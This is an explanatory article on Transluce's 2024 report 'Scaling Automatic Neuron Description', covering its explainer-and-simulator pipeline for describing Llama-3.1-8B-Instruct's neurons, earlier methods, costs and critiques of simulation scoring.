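# Transluce's "Scaling Automatic Neuron Description" (2024)

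## Automatic neuron description before October 2024

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* on 23 October 2024. The authors, Dami Choi, Vincent Huang, Kevin Meng, Daniel D. Johnson, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, released with it a database of written descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They also released an 8-billion-parameter model that writes such descriptions.

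The report belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Transluce published it as part of the lab's launch. In its founding letter, Transluce argued that companies building AI have a commercial conflict of interest in judging its safety, so outsiders need inspection tools that they can check and use themselves. Existing methods also required a lot of work from human researchers, and the lab wanted AI systems to do most of it.

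### Neurons and their activations

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which 32 successive layers then update. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. An MLP neuron is one unit in the feed-forward part. For every token it reads the residual stream and outputs one number, its activation. In Llama the formula is

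$$\phi(z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the residual stream at that token and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are lists of weights that the model learned in training. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero, so the $w_1$ factor works as a gate. The $w_2$ factor can have either sign, which is why a Llama neuron can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. An activation near zero means that the neuron contributes next to nothing at that token. A large activation of either sign means that it adds a good deal to the residual stream.

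Nobody assigns a meaning to a neuron during training, so to find out what it responds to, a researcher runs a lot of text through the model, collects the excerpts on which the neuron activates most strongly (its exemplars) and looks for what they share. For example, one Llama neuron has exemplars about Q-learning, upper confidence bounds and off-policy learning, which a person who knows the field can quickly label "reinforcement learning terms".

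Language models have too many neurons for people to describe by hand. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, has 14,336 neurons in each layer and 458,752 in all, and each needs one description for its positive side and one for its negative side. In Transluce's own experiments, the human annotator spent about 3.6 minutes on one side of each neuron. At that pace, describing the whole model would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work.

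### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

Researchers had already automated neuron description for vision models when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write the descriptions. Their subject model, the one whose neurons they wanted to describe, was GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 MLP neurons.

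*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest peak activations. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each paired with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 in this role is called the explainer.

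A fluent description can still be wrong, so the team added a test. In a separate prompt GPT-4 got the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and had to predict the activation on each token. In this role it is the simulator. Its prediction is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gives to each. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

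$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

where a bar marks the mean over all tokens. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relation.

In an invented four-token example of how the score behaves, a neuron fires only on city names and has two candidate descriptions.

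| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "names of cities" | Prediction from "words about travel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| tickets | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Paris | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| soon | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The formula gives 55/√(75 × 43), or about 0.97, for the precise description and 15/√(75 × 27), or about 0.33, for the over-broad one. Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 8 where the truth is 10 does not lower the score. The precise description falls short of 1 only because of the stray 2 on "soon". The broad description scores lower only because the text contains "train" and "tickets". If two words unrelated to travel replaced them, both descriptions would score 0.97.

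The choice of scoring text matters a lot because most neurons fire rarely, and a handful of random excerpts may contain no strong activation. The OpenAI team therefore mixed random excerpts with ones on which the neuron was highly active. They also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs and measures how much the model's output changes. This test took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation instead.

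The scores were low, averaging 0.151 across GPT-2 XL, the figure Choi and colleagues quote for comparison with their own. OpenAI conceded on its summary page that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that GPT-4 still did worse than human writers. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting. Scores also fell in deeper layers and, as Atkinson and Feucht note, dropped sharply as the subject model grew, which suggested that the method would work less well on a larger, newer model.

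Some of the weakness came from the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed the explainer plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, instead of a number after every token. This shortened the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and, with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. The format made no significant difference with GPT-4, so better formatting mainly helped weaker and cheaper explainers.

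Cost was the other obstacle, and most of it came from the scoring. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million units by earlier methods would cost about $200,000. By its count, simulation on just five examples used some 24,000 prompt tokens, against fewer than 1,000 for writing the description. (Transluce's answer was a small simulator fine-tuned for the job.)

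### A harder test of the best descriptions

Even a high score turned out to be weak evidence that a description was accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) evaluated OpenAI's descriptions of 300 neurons, sampled from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. They interpreted each description strictly, as meaning that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

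For each neuron, they built two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit the description and put them in sentences, and they checked whether the neuron fired on them. For the second, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the description. They reviewed the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

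Precision, the share of strings fitting the description on which the neuron fired, was 0.64. Recall, the share of strings activating the neuron that fit its description, was 0.50. The F1 score, their harmonic mean averaged over neurons, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore informative but contained many errors. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and another labelled as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

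The recall figure is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had said only that such descriptions cover most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. But the same low threshold makes high precision easier to achieve, and precision was still only 0.64.

A description can score above 0.8 and be wrong a third of the time because the scoring text may not contain the words that would reveal its errors. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description covers is wrong. The score reflects this error only if "2001" appears in the scoring text, which consisted of five top excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. EleutherAI also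 concluded that simulation scoring favours recall and can give over-broad descriptions high scores.

In the second half of the study, Huang and colleagues tested whether the described neurons affect the model's answers, since a neuron can fire on years without the model using it to reason about years. They chose tasks that the model solves perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is", then reran the prompt with chosen neurons set to the values they take when the year is 2000. If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. The team devised two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. Together, these concepts covered about 80,000 of the descriptions.

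On most tasks, picking neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as picking them at random. Descriptions did better on tasks involving numbers, but even there, the simpler method of picking the neurons whose activations correlated most with the relevant tokens worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Groups of hundreds of neurons therefore did matter for these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them. Changing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour as predicted in any of the tasks. This result is directly relevant to Transluce's project, because the lab wanted users to find neurons by their descriptions and then edit them to steer the model.

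### Sparse autoencoders, and the case for staying with neurons

By then many researchers suspected that individual neurons were the wrong thing to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short phrase covers all four. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many combinations. This works as long as few of the concepts are present at once.

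The OpenAI team had also found a hint of this. They searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well. These combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in that layer. The search optimised the score directly, which exaggerates the combinations' advantage, but the gap is still very large.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for such combinations systematically. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, none of them negative, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions $d_i$:

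$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i(x)$. The penalty drives most of them to zero, so that each input is explained by a few active features, and the hope is that each feature then stands for one thing.

Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, reports that a blinded human judge rated the features well above the neurons, and that automatic scoring gave the same result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's simulation score and also found SAE features easier to describe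 than the alternatives, but this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Inside MLP layers, where Transluce would later work, many of their features never activated.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, using SAEs with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, and each SAE covered only one point in the middle of the model. Reconstruction also loses information. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that passing GPT-4's activations through an SAE reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

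Transluce went against the trend by choosing neurons. Choi and colleagues stress that their method works on any feature, including SAE features, and define a feature as any function from a model's internal state to a number. They started with neurons mainly because good neuron descriptions had already proved useful in their own tools, and because neurons come with the model, while SAEs take additional compute to train.

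They also suggest that it may be useful to observe polysemantic neurons as they are. In pilot experiments, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They argue that if superposition causes such misfires, observing the neurons where concepts overlap could reveal where some of a model's errors come from. That hope is reasonable, but the way the descriptions are produced can hide the overlap. An explainer given only the strongest exemplars will write "bible" and omit the neuron's other uses, so a user learns of them only by noticing that the neuron is active on unrelated text.

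## How Transluce wrote and released the descriptions

Transluce used an explainer and a simulator, as OpenAI had, but fine-tuned both models and had the explainer generate many candidate descriptions of each neuron instead of one. It then used the simulator to pick the best candidate, and trained better explainers on the selected descriptions.

### Collecting exemplars

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on web text before training it to chat, so Choi and colleagues looked for exemplars in both web pages and chats. They used all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. Excerpts run to 95 tokens. The first 30 are the fixed preamble that comes before any Llama chat, which leaves 65 for the text itself. For a chat, these 65 tokens are the opening of the conversation, so nothing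 from deep inside a long conversation can appear among the exemplars. For FineWeb, they are a random stretch of a page, given to the model as if a user had typed it.

The team divided the excerpts into three equal parts, each with as many chats as web texts. It gave the explainer exemplars from the training part, used the simulator to score candidate descriptions on the validation part, and kept the test part for the final comparison with human-written descriptions.

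A Llama neuron can have strongly negative activations, so each neuron needs a second set of exemplars for its negative side. With $g = w_1 \cdot z$ and $u = w_2 \cdot z$, the activation formula becomes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$. If $g = 3$ and $u = -2$, the gate $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is about 2.86 and the activation is about −5.7. The two sides of a neuron are sometimes related. One neuron's most negative exemplars mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones mention the eastern Sierra, the east coast and a timestamp that fits US Eastern time.

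Two sets per neuron still do not separate everything a gated neuron can do. If $g$ and $u$ are both negative, the activation is positive, though usually small, since SiLU never falls below about −0.28. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, another open model, that can push the model towards the word "again". They found no pattern in its strongest positive activations, but the weaker ones, which came from two negative factors, often occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". Transluce's pipeline would have missed this because it records only the most extreme activations. One neuron in another model doesn't show how common the problem is. But Choi and colleagues similarly noticed that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on neurons whose activations were well below the top range, and the descriptions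 may not cover such cases.

### Writing the candidates

For each polarity, the explainer gets instructions, one worked example and 10 to 20 exemplars. Double braces mark the tokens on which the neuron was strongly active, so an exemplar for a neuron that responds to deadlines might read "Submissions are {{due}} September 1st". The threshold for marking a token varies so that every prompt shows at least three marked tokens. The worked example is one of 19 "neuron puzzles". Lee and colleagues explain that these are artificial activation patterns that OpenAI's researchers built by hand to fit a known correct description.

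Choi and colleagues tested this prompt against several alternatives, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the explainer. Replacing the braces with OpenAI's original format, which lists every token with its activation, lowered the average simulation score on 2,000 neurons. This test was biased towards the braces, because the simulator was trained on descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from brace-marked text. The team therefore repeated it on 100 neurons with an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, and the original format again scored lower.

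The result agrees with what Lee and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5. In their tests, bracketing the active tokens within the text beat OpenAI's format, but listing the tokens after the text beat it by more. Choi and colleagues do not report testing the list format.

Putting more worked examples in the prompt also lowered scores in a test on 1,000 neurons. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the explainer reasons step by step before it answers, lowered them in a test on 2,000. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes make the candidates more alike, which leaves the simulator less to choose from. They concede that this cannot fully explain the effect of the worked examples, since extra examples lowered scores even when the explainer wrote only one candidate.

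The team's most effective technique was best-of-k sampling, in which the explainer writes k candidate descriptions and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest simulation score. The candidates need to vary, so each comes from a slightly different prompt, with its own selection of exemplars and its own puzzle as the worked example.

Choi and colleagues illustrate this with the positive side of L31/N8883, a neuron in the last layer (the numbering starts at 0). Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The explainer's five candidates, slightly shortened, were:

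| Candidate description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |

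The exemplars are on unrelated subjects but share the letters "ab", in "ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and, in Cyrillic, the Russian "наборов". Only one candidate captures this. The candidate about stability describes a meaning, though the exemplars share only a spelling, and "delimited terms" seems to describe the braces in the prompt rather than anything in the text. A candidate picked at random from the five would score 0.25 on average.

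### Scoring the candidates

The simulator scores each candidate by a single correlation across all the tokens in 25 validation excerpts, made up of the 20 on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. The random excerpts are meant to penalise over-broad descriptions, which lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none. OpenAI's scoring set also had five random excerpts, but only five top ones. Transluce's set therefore tests more thoroughly whether a description covers the neuron's strongest activations, but is no better at catching one that covers too much. The weakness that Huang and colleagues had pointed out in OpenAI's scoring therefore remains.

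Scoring this many descriptions required a simulator that used less compute. With 25 candidates for each polarity, the 458,752 neurons have about 22.9 million candidate descriptions, and testing each on 25 excerpts takes about 573 million simulations. OpenAI's method gave written instructions to a general-purpose model, and only a large model can do the task that way. The prompt is long because each token of the excerpt needs a separator and a placeholder. The method also needs the model's probabilities for the numbers 0 to 10, which most commercial models do not provide.

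Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct specifically for this task. Their simulator takes a description and the plain excerpt, and at each token it predicts the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, rather than the next token. It needs no instructions or worked examples, and it processes the whole excerpt in one pass through a fairly small model.

Training such a simulator raises a circular problem. It should learn from accurate descriptions paired with real activations, but people are too slow to write enough accurate descriptions, and picking out the accurate ones automatically takes a simulator. The team got around this in two stages:

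- **A rough simulator.** They took 2,000 random neurons, plus 109 with a description that mentioned one of the special markers Llama uses to structure a chat. Both polarities of these neurons gave 4,218 sets of 25 excerpts, or about 105,000 excerpts. They paired each excerpt with a random candidate description, good or bad, and trained the model to predict the real activations.
- **The final simulator.** They took a new sample of 2,000 neurons, used the rough simulator to find the best candidate for each, and trained a second simulator on these better descriptions, with five excerpts per set. This run was much shorter, at 650 steps of 32 excerpts against 1,500 steps of 64.

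The rough simulator was trained on many wrong descriptions, so it probably relies on descriptions less than it should. This matters little if it can still distinguish good candidates from bad ones, which is all the second stage uses it for. Choi and colleagues raise a more serious concern, that a simulator trained this way may pick up links between wording and activations that a human reader would not see, and so favor descriptions that are less useful to people.

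Many neurons respond to the special markers that open and close a turn in a chat. The simulator shares Llama's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and at first it could not score descriptions that mentioned these markers. The team added four tokens to stand for the markers and used those in the simulator's input instead.

### Three explainers

The same winning descriptions could also improve the explainer. A model that usually needs dozens of attempts to write a good description should need fewer after training on the best attempts. Transluce distilled the explainer this way twice, which gave it three explainers.

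| Explainer | Training data | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as OpenAI supplies it | None from Transluce | 50 candidates for each polarity of 2,000 neurons |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | The best of each 50 | 25 candidates for each polarity of all 458,752 neurons; the best of each 25 form the database |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Database descriptions of 8,000 neurons | Descriptions for Transluce's comparisons and for anyone who downloads it |

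Both fine-tuned explainers received 10 to 20 exemplars in the same format as before, but no worked example, because they had learned the task in training.

A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions in the database, not the 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer that Transluce released. This is easy to miss because the report opens by announcing the explainer and the database together and adds that an 8B model can generate the descriptions cheaply. The Llama explainer scored slightly higher, but the team used GPT-4o-mini because it could produce descriptions faster. The Llama explainer could run only as fast as the team's GPUs allowed, while GPT-4o-mini was limited only by how fast OpenAI's servers would accept requests. The Llama explainer also learned from descriptions already in the database, which further suggests that it didn't write them.

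Running the released explainer on a neuron will generally give a different description from the one in the database, probably of similar quality. Nobody outside Transluce can rerun the exact process that produced the database's descriptions, because it depends on a fine-tuned version of a commercial model whose weights OpenAI does not publish.

### The release

The database has one description for each polarity of each neuron, 917,504 in all. Researchers refer to an entry by layer, neuron and sign. For example, L23/N8079− is the negative polarity of neuron 8079 in layer 23, and its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

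Transluce published the report on 23 October 2024, before releasing the model weights and code. On 31 October, it uploaded the explainer and the final simulator to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and opened the code repository, Transluce's *observatory* (2024). The repository also has the code for Monitor, the lab's interface for inspecting and steering the model. The code and the explainer's weights have an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. The page for Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer* doesn't explain how to use the model, so users have to work out the prompt format from the report and the code.

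Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to this part of the code, also links to the exemplars, a 427-gigabyte download. Readers can use them to check a description against the text behind it, and other researchers can use them to write competing descriptions. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote competing descriptions from them within three months, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

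Applying the pipeline to another model is harder. According to the guide, the simulator and the subject model must share a tokenizer, and code for training new simulators was coming "soon". In practice, the released models work directly only with Llama 3 and its close relatives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had no fine-tuned explainer or simulator for the tokenizer of the open-weight model Qwen3 32B, so in *ADAG* they used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe groups of its neurons. Describing other features of a Llama model is easier, but can still require a new simulator. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) followed Transluce's recipe to train one for SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, using existing feature labels from the website Neuronpedia as the descriptions.

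Arora and colleagues did use the released pair for Llama itself. In the text they gave the explainer, braces marked tokens that had influenced a group of neurons, rather than tokens on which a single neuron fired. Many of the descriptions were sensible, but some had braces copied into them, and one began with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader". These errors are weak evidence about how the explainer handles ordinary exemplars, because the input was unusual: nearly identical questions about state capitals. They do suggest that users should check the explainer's output when their data look different from Transluce's.

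### What it cost

Choi and colleagues put the cost at about $0.046 per neuron. Writing the candidates with the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini cost $15,951, and scoring them took 2,891 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which cost $5,174. The total of $21,125, divided among 458,752 neurons, matches their figure and is about 2.3 cents per finished description. EleutherAI's estimate for earlier methods is about 13 cents per description. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different models and procedures, but Transluce's costs were clearly lower, even though it wrote and scored 25 candidates for every description it kept.

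Transluce spent most of the money on input tokens for GPT-4o-mini, which processed 50.8 billion tokens and generated 595 million, or about 2,200 in and 26 out per candidate description. Scoring cost less, at under half a second of GPU time per candidate, whereas simulation had previously accounted for most of the cost.

Transluce's report gives the number of candidates for each description as 25, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the report, gives it as 20. The figure of 25 is very likely right. According to the report, scoring one description for every neuron would take 116 GPU hours, and 25 times that is 2,900 hours, almost exactly what the team used.

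The $0.046 covers only the final production run. It excludes computing the exemplars, which Transluce says took about 64 hours on two A100s. At the price the team paid for scoring, about $1.79 per GPU hour, that adds roughly $230, or a twentieth of a cent per neuron. Even if the 64 hours covered only one of the three parts of the data, the total would stay below $700. The figure also excludes the 200,000 candidates used for the first distillation, but these were fewer than 1% of the number in the production run. The training runs, the prompt tests and the six authors' working time are not included either. The authors' time probably cost far more than the computing.

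## Evidence from predicting activations

Choi and colleagues judged the quality of the descriptions by comparing them with a person's. Four experts first described several random neurons, and the team picked the expert whose descriptions consistently scored higher, who was also a co-author of the report. This annotator then described one randomly chosen polarity of each of 100 random neurons from across the model.

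The annotator worked from the same exemplars as the explainer, without seeing the explainer's descriptions, and could score a draft with the simulator and revise it. The annotator spent six hours on the task and wrote an average of 3.01 drafts per neuron. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini generated the machine descriptions, and the pipeline chose from 25 candidates. For both human and machine, the team kept the description with the best validation score and then scored it on the test excerpts.

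The fine-tuned simulator was trained on descriptions from a similar explainer, which could have biased its scores towards machine-written descriptions. The team therefore rescored the descriptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that used OpenAI's simulation prompt and had not been fine-tuned for the task.

| Simulator | Machine average | Human average | Machine ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
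| Fine-tuned Llama, 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prompted Llama, 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons | 0.02 |

With either simulator, the automatic descriptions score 11 or 12% higher than the human ones. But the comparison uses 25 automatic attempts and about three human ones, so it doesn't show whether a machine or a person writes the better description on the first try. A user who runs an explainer only once can expect a lower score than the table shows.

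"Matches or beats humans" therefore means that the machine descriptions got higher simulation scores than one annotator's descriptions. The study had no human judges compare the descriptions for accuracy or usefulness. For the neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, the machine description, "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" with three examples, scored 0.83. The annotator's description, "Terms related to reinforcement learning" with seven examples, scored 0.74. A reader would learn much the same from either, but the 0.09 gap between their scores is larger than the average gap between machine and human.

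Neurons whose descriptions by the human annotator scored low also tended to have low-scoring machine descriptions. Choi and colleagues take this as a good sign that the same neurons are hard for the simulator and the human, though not as proof that the simulator's scores match human preferences. It is fairly weak evidence even that the same neurons are hard for both, because the same simulator scored both sets of descriptions, and a neuron it handles badly would lower both scores.

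### Scores across the model

A correlation of 0.61 means that the predictions account for about 37% of the variance in a neuron's activations on the scoring text, compared with 14% for a correlation of 0.38. Both cases used the same descriptions, so the whole difference comes from the simulator.

This makes it hard to compare Transluce's scores with the average of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL. Choi and colleagues point out that even OpenAI's prompt format scored above 0.151 in Transluce's setup, and that the subject model and the text also differed. The problem extends beyond these two studies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline. Studies also use the word "simulation" for different tests. In the 2026 study, the scorer predicts one number for a whole text, whereas OpenAI's and Transluce's simulators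 predict one for every token.

Comparisons within Transluce's own setup are safer. The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again, whereas in GPT-2 XL scores fell in deeper layers. All three of Transluce's explainers produced the same pattern, so a quirk of one explainer is unlikely to be the cause. In most layers the most common scores are close to 0.5 or higher, but in layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31 the scores have two separate peaks, so the average does not describe a typical neuron well there.

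Descriptions may get worse up to layer 11 partly because more neurons depend on text further back. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues took 128 random Llama neurons from each layer and traced their strongest activations back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activation only in the first three layers, and nearby text mattered less and less in deeper layers. This would not explain why descriptions improve after layer 11.

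### More candidates and distillation

Choi and colleagues also measured how much each extra candidate helps. Using the original GPT-4o-mini on 2,000 random neurons, they fitted a power law to the average best score for up to 25 candidates, and the curve correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50. A power law that levels off has the form

$$s(k) = s_\infty - a\,k^{-b}$$

where $s(k)$ is the average score of the best of $k$ candidates, $s_\infty$ is the ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Each doubling of $k$ removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling. If $b$ were 0.5, for instance, going from one candidate to four would halve that distance, and halving it again would take 16. Most of the benefit therefore comes early.

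Distillation raised scores at every number of samples. Fifty samples from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored as well as about 150 from the original. The figure of 150 appears to be an extrapolation, because the team drew only 50 samples from the original. Distilling again into Llama helped much less. In both cases, the new explainer could reach a higher score than the one it had learned from.

Chance inflates these scores slightly. Except in the human comparison, they all come from the validation excerpts, which the pipeline also used to choose each neuron's description, and the highest of 25 scores is probably due partly to luck. On 100 random neurons, validation and test scores were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average, with the test score usually slightly lower. Overfitting to particular excerpts is therefore a minor problem at 25 candidates.

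If the simulator gives high scores to descriptions whose wording means little to people, testing on fresh excerpts won't reveal the problem, because the simulator scores those excerpts too. An explainer trained on the highest-scoring descriptions would learn the same wording, and the gains from distillation would look just as good. To address this, Choi and colleagues suggest collecting the activations that people would predict from a description and training the simulator to match them.

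### Descriptions that cover too much

EleutherAI illustrates the bias towards broad descriptions with a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad but can still get a high correlation.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show how much this bias depends on the choice of text. They tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions on vision and language models, starting with correct labels, which mark the inputs that contain a neuron's concept. To imitate a description that is too narrow, they deleted half of these labels at random. To imitate one that is too broad, they added wrong labels at random until there were twice as many. A reliable score should drop after either change, and they required a drop for more than 90% of neurons.

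They also tested whether correct descriptions scored higher than incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. The table shows their results for Pearson correlation under two ways of choosing the inputs.

| Test | Inputs sampled evenly | Half top-activating, half random |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons whose score drops when labels are missing | 99% | 88% |
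| Neurons whose score drops when there are extra labels | 99.9% | 60% |
| Ranking of correct descriptions above incorrect ones (1 is perfect) | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Correlation on evenly sampled inputs ranked descriptions better than the other measures did. Oversampling the top activations makes it unreliable, because the score then mostly reflects whether a description covers the strongest cases. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions.

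Transluce's scoring set is weighted more heavily toward top excerpts than the one they tested, with 20 for every five random ones. The simulator predicts an activation for every token, which is a partial safeguard, because a description scores worse if it covers inactive words in the top excerpts. But the top excerpts for the "stop" feature may not contain any "stop" on which it is inactive. After pilot experiments with their interface, Choi and colleagues also called for a stricter score, based on precision. They had found that steering benefits from descriptions that also rule out related contexts in which the neuron is inactive.

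EleutherAI's alternatives to simulation replace the token-by-token predictions with yes-or-no questions:

- **Detection.** A language model reads the description and a few texts, and picks out the texts that activate the feature. The texts include five from each tenth of the feature's activation range and 20 random ones that don't activate it.
- **Fuzzing.** Every text activates the feature, but some have the wrong words marked, and the model must decide which markings fit the description. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the description is about American football positions. One text has "tight end" marked, which fits. Another is about line coaches but has "about" and "men" marked, which doesn't.

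Both tests cover weak and strong activations. They need about 780 prompt tokens for five examples, roughly a thirtieth of what simulation needs. Their average result had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the tests and simulation measure related but not identical things.

However, they don't solve the problem of broad descriptions. EleutherAI concedes that both still favour recall, because random text seldom contains near misses. EleutherAI used balanced accuracy, which dropped for only 54% of neurons when there were extra labels in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. In fuzzing, the model also recognised almost none of the wrongly marked texts.

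A stricter test is to have a model write ten new texts from the description and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of descriptions produced no text that did, though this may be partly due to the model that wrote the texts. EleutherAI also proposes using texts that activate similar features as near misses.

Showing the explainer only top exemplars can also make its descriptions too narrow. EleutherAI found this for SAE features of GPT-2, where descriptions based only on the strongest examples did worse than those based on examples from the whole activation range. Choi and colleagues say their pipeline could easily include weaker activations. Currently, a description in the database can have a high score even if it doesn't cover the neuron's weaker activations and also fits text outside the scoring set that doesn't activate the neuron.

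### Neurons with several meanings

A single description may also leave out some of what a neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to describe each meaning of a neuron separately. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions from the exemplars and splits them into single conditions, such as "the neuron activates on the symbol #". The system then clusters similar conditions and treats each cluster as one meaning. GPT-4o revises the description of each meaning for up to five rounds, using the simulation scores of earlier versions as feedback.

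The system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The revisions raised Llama's scores by about 0.05, for example from 0.334 to 0.390 in layer 10.

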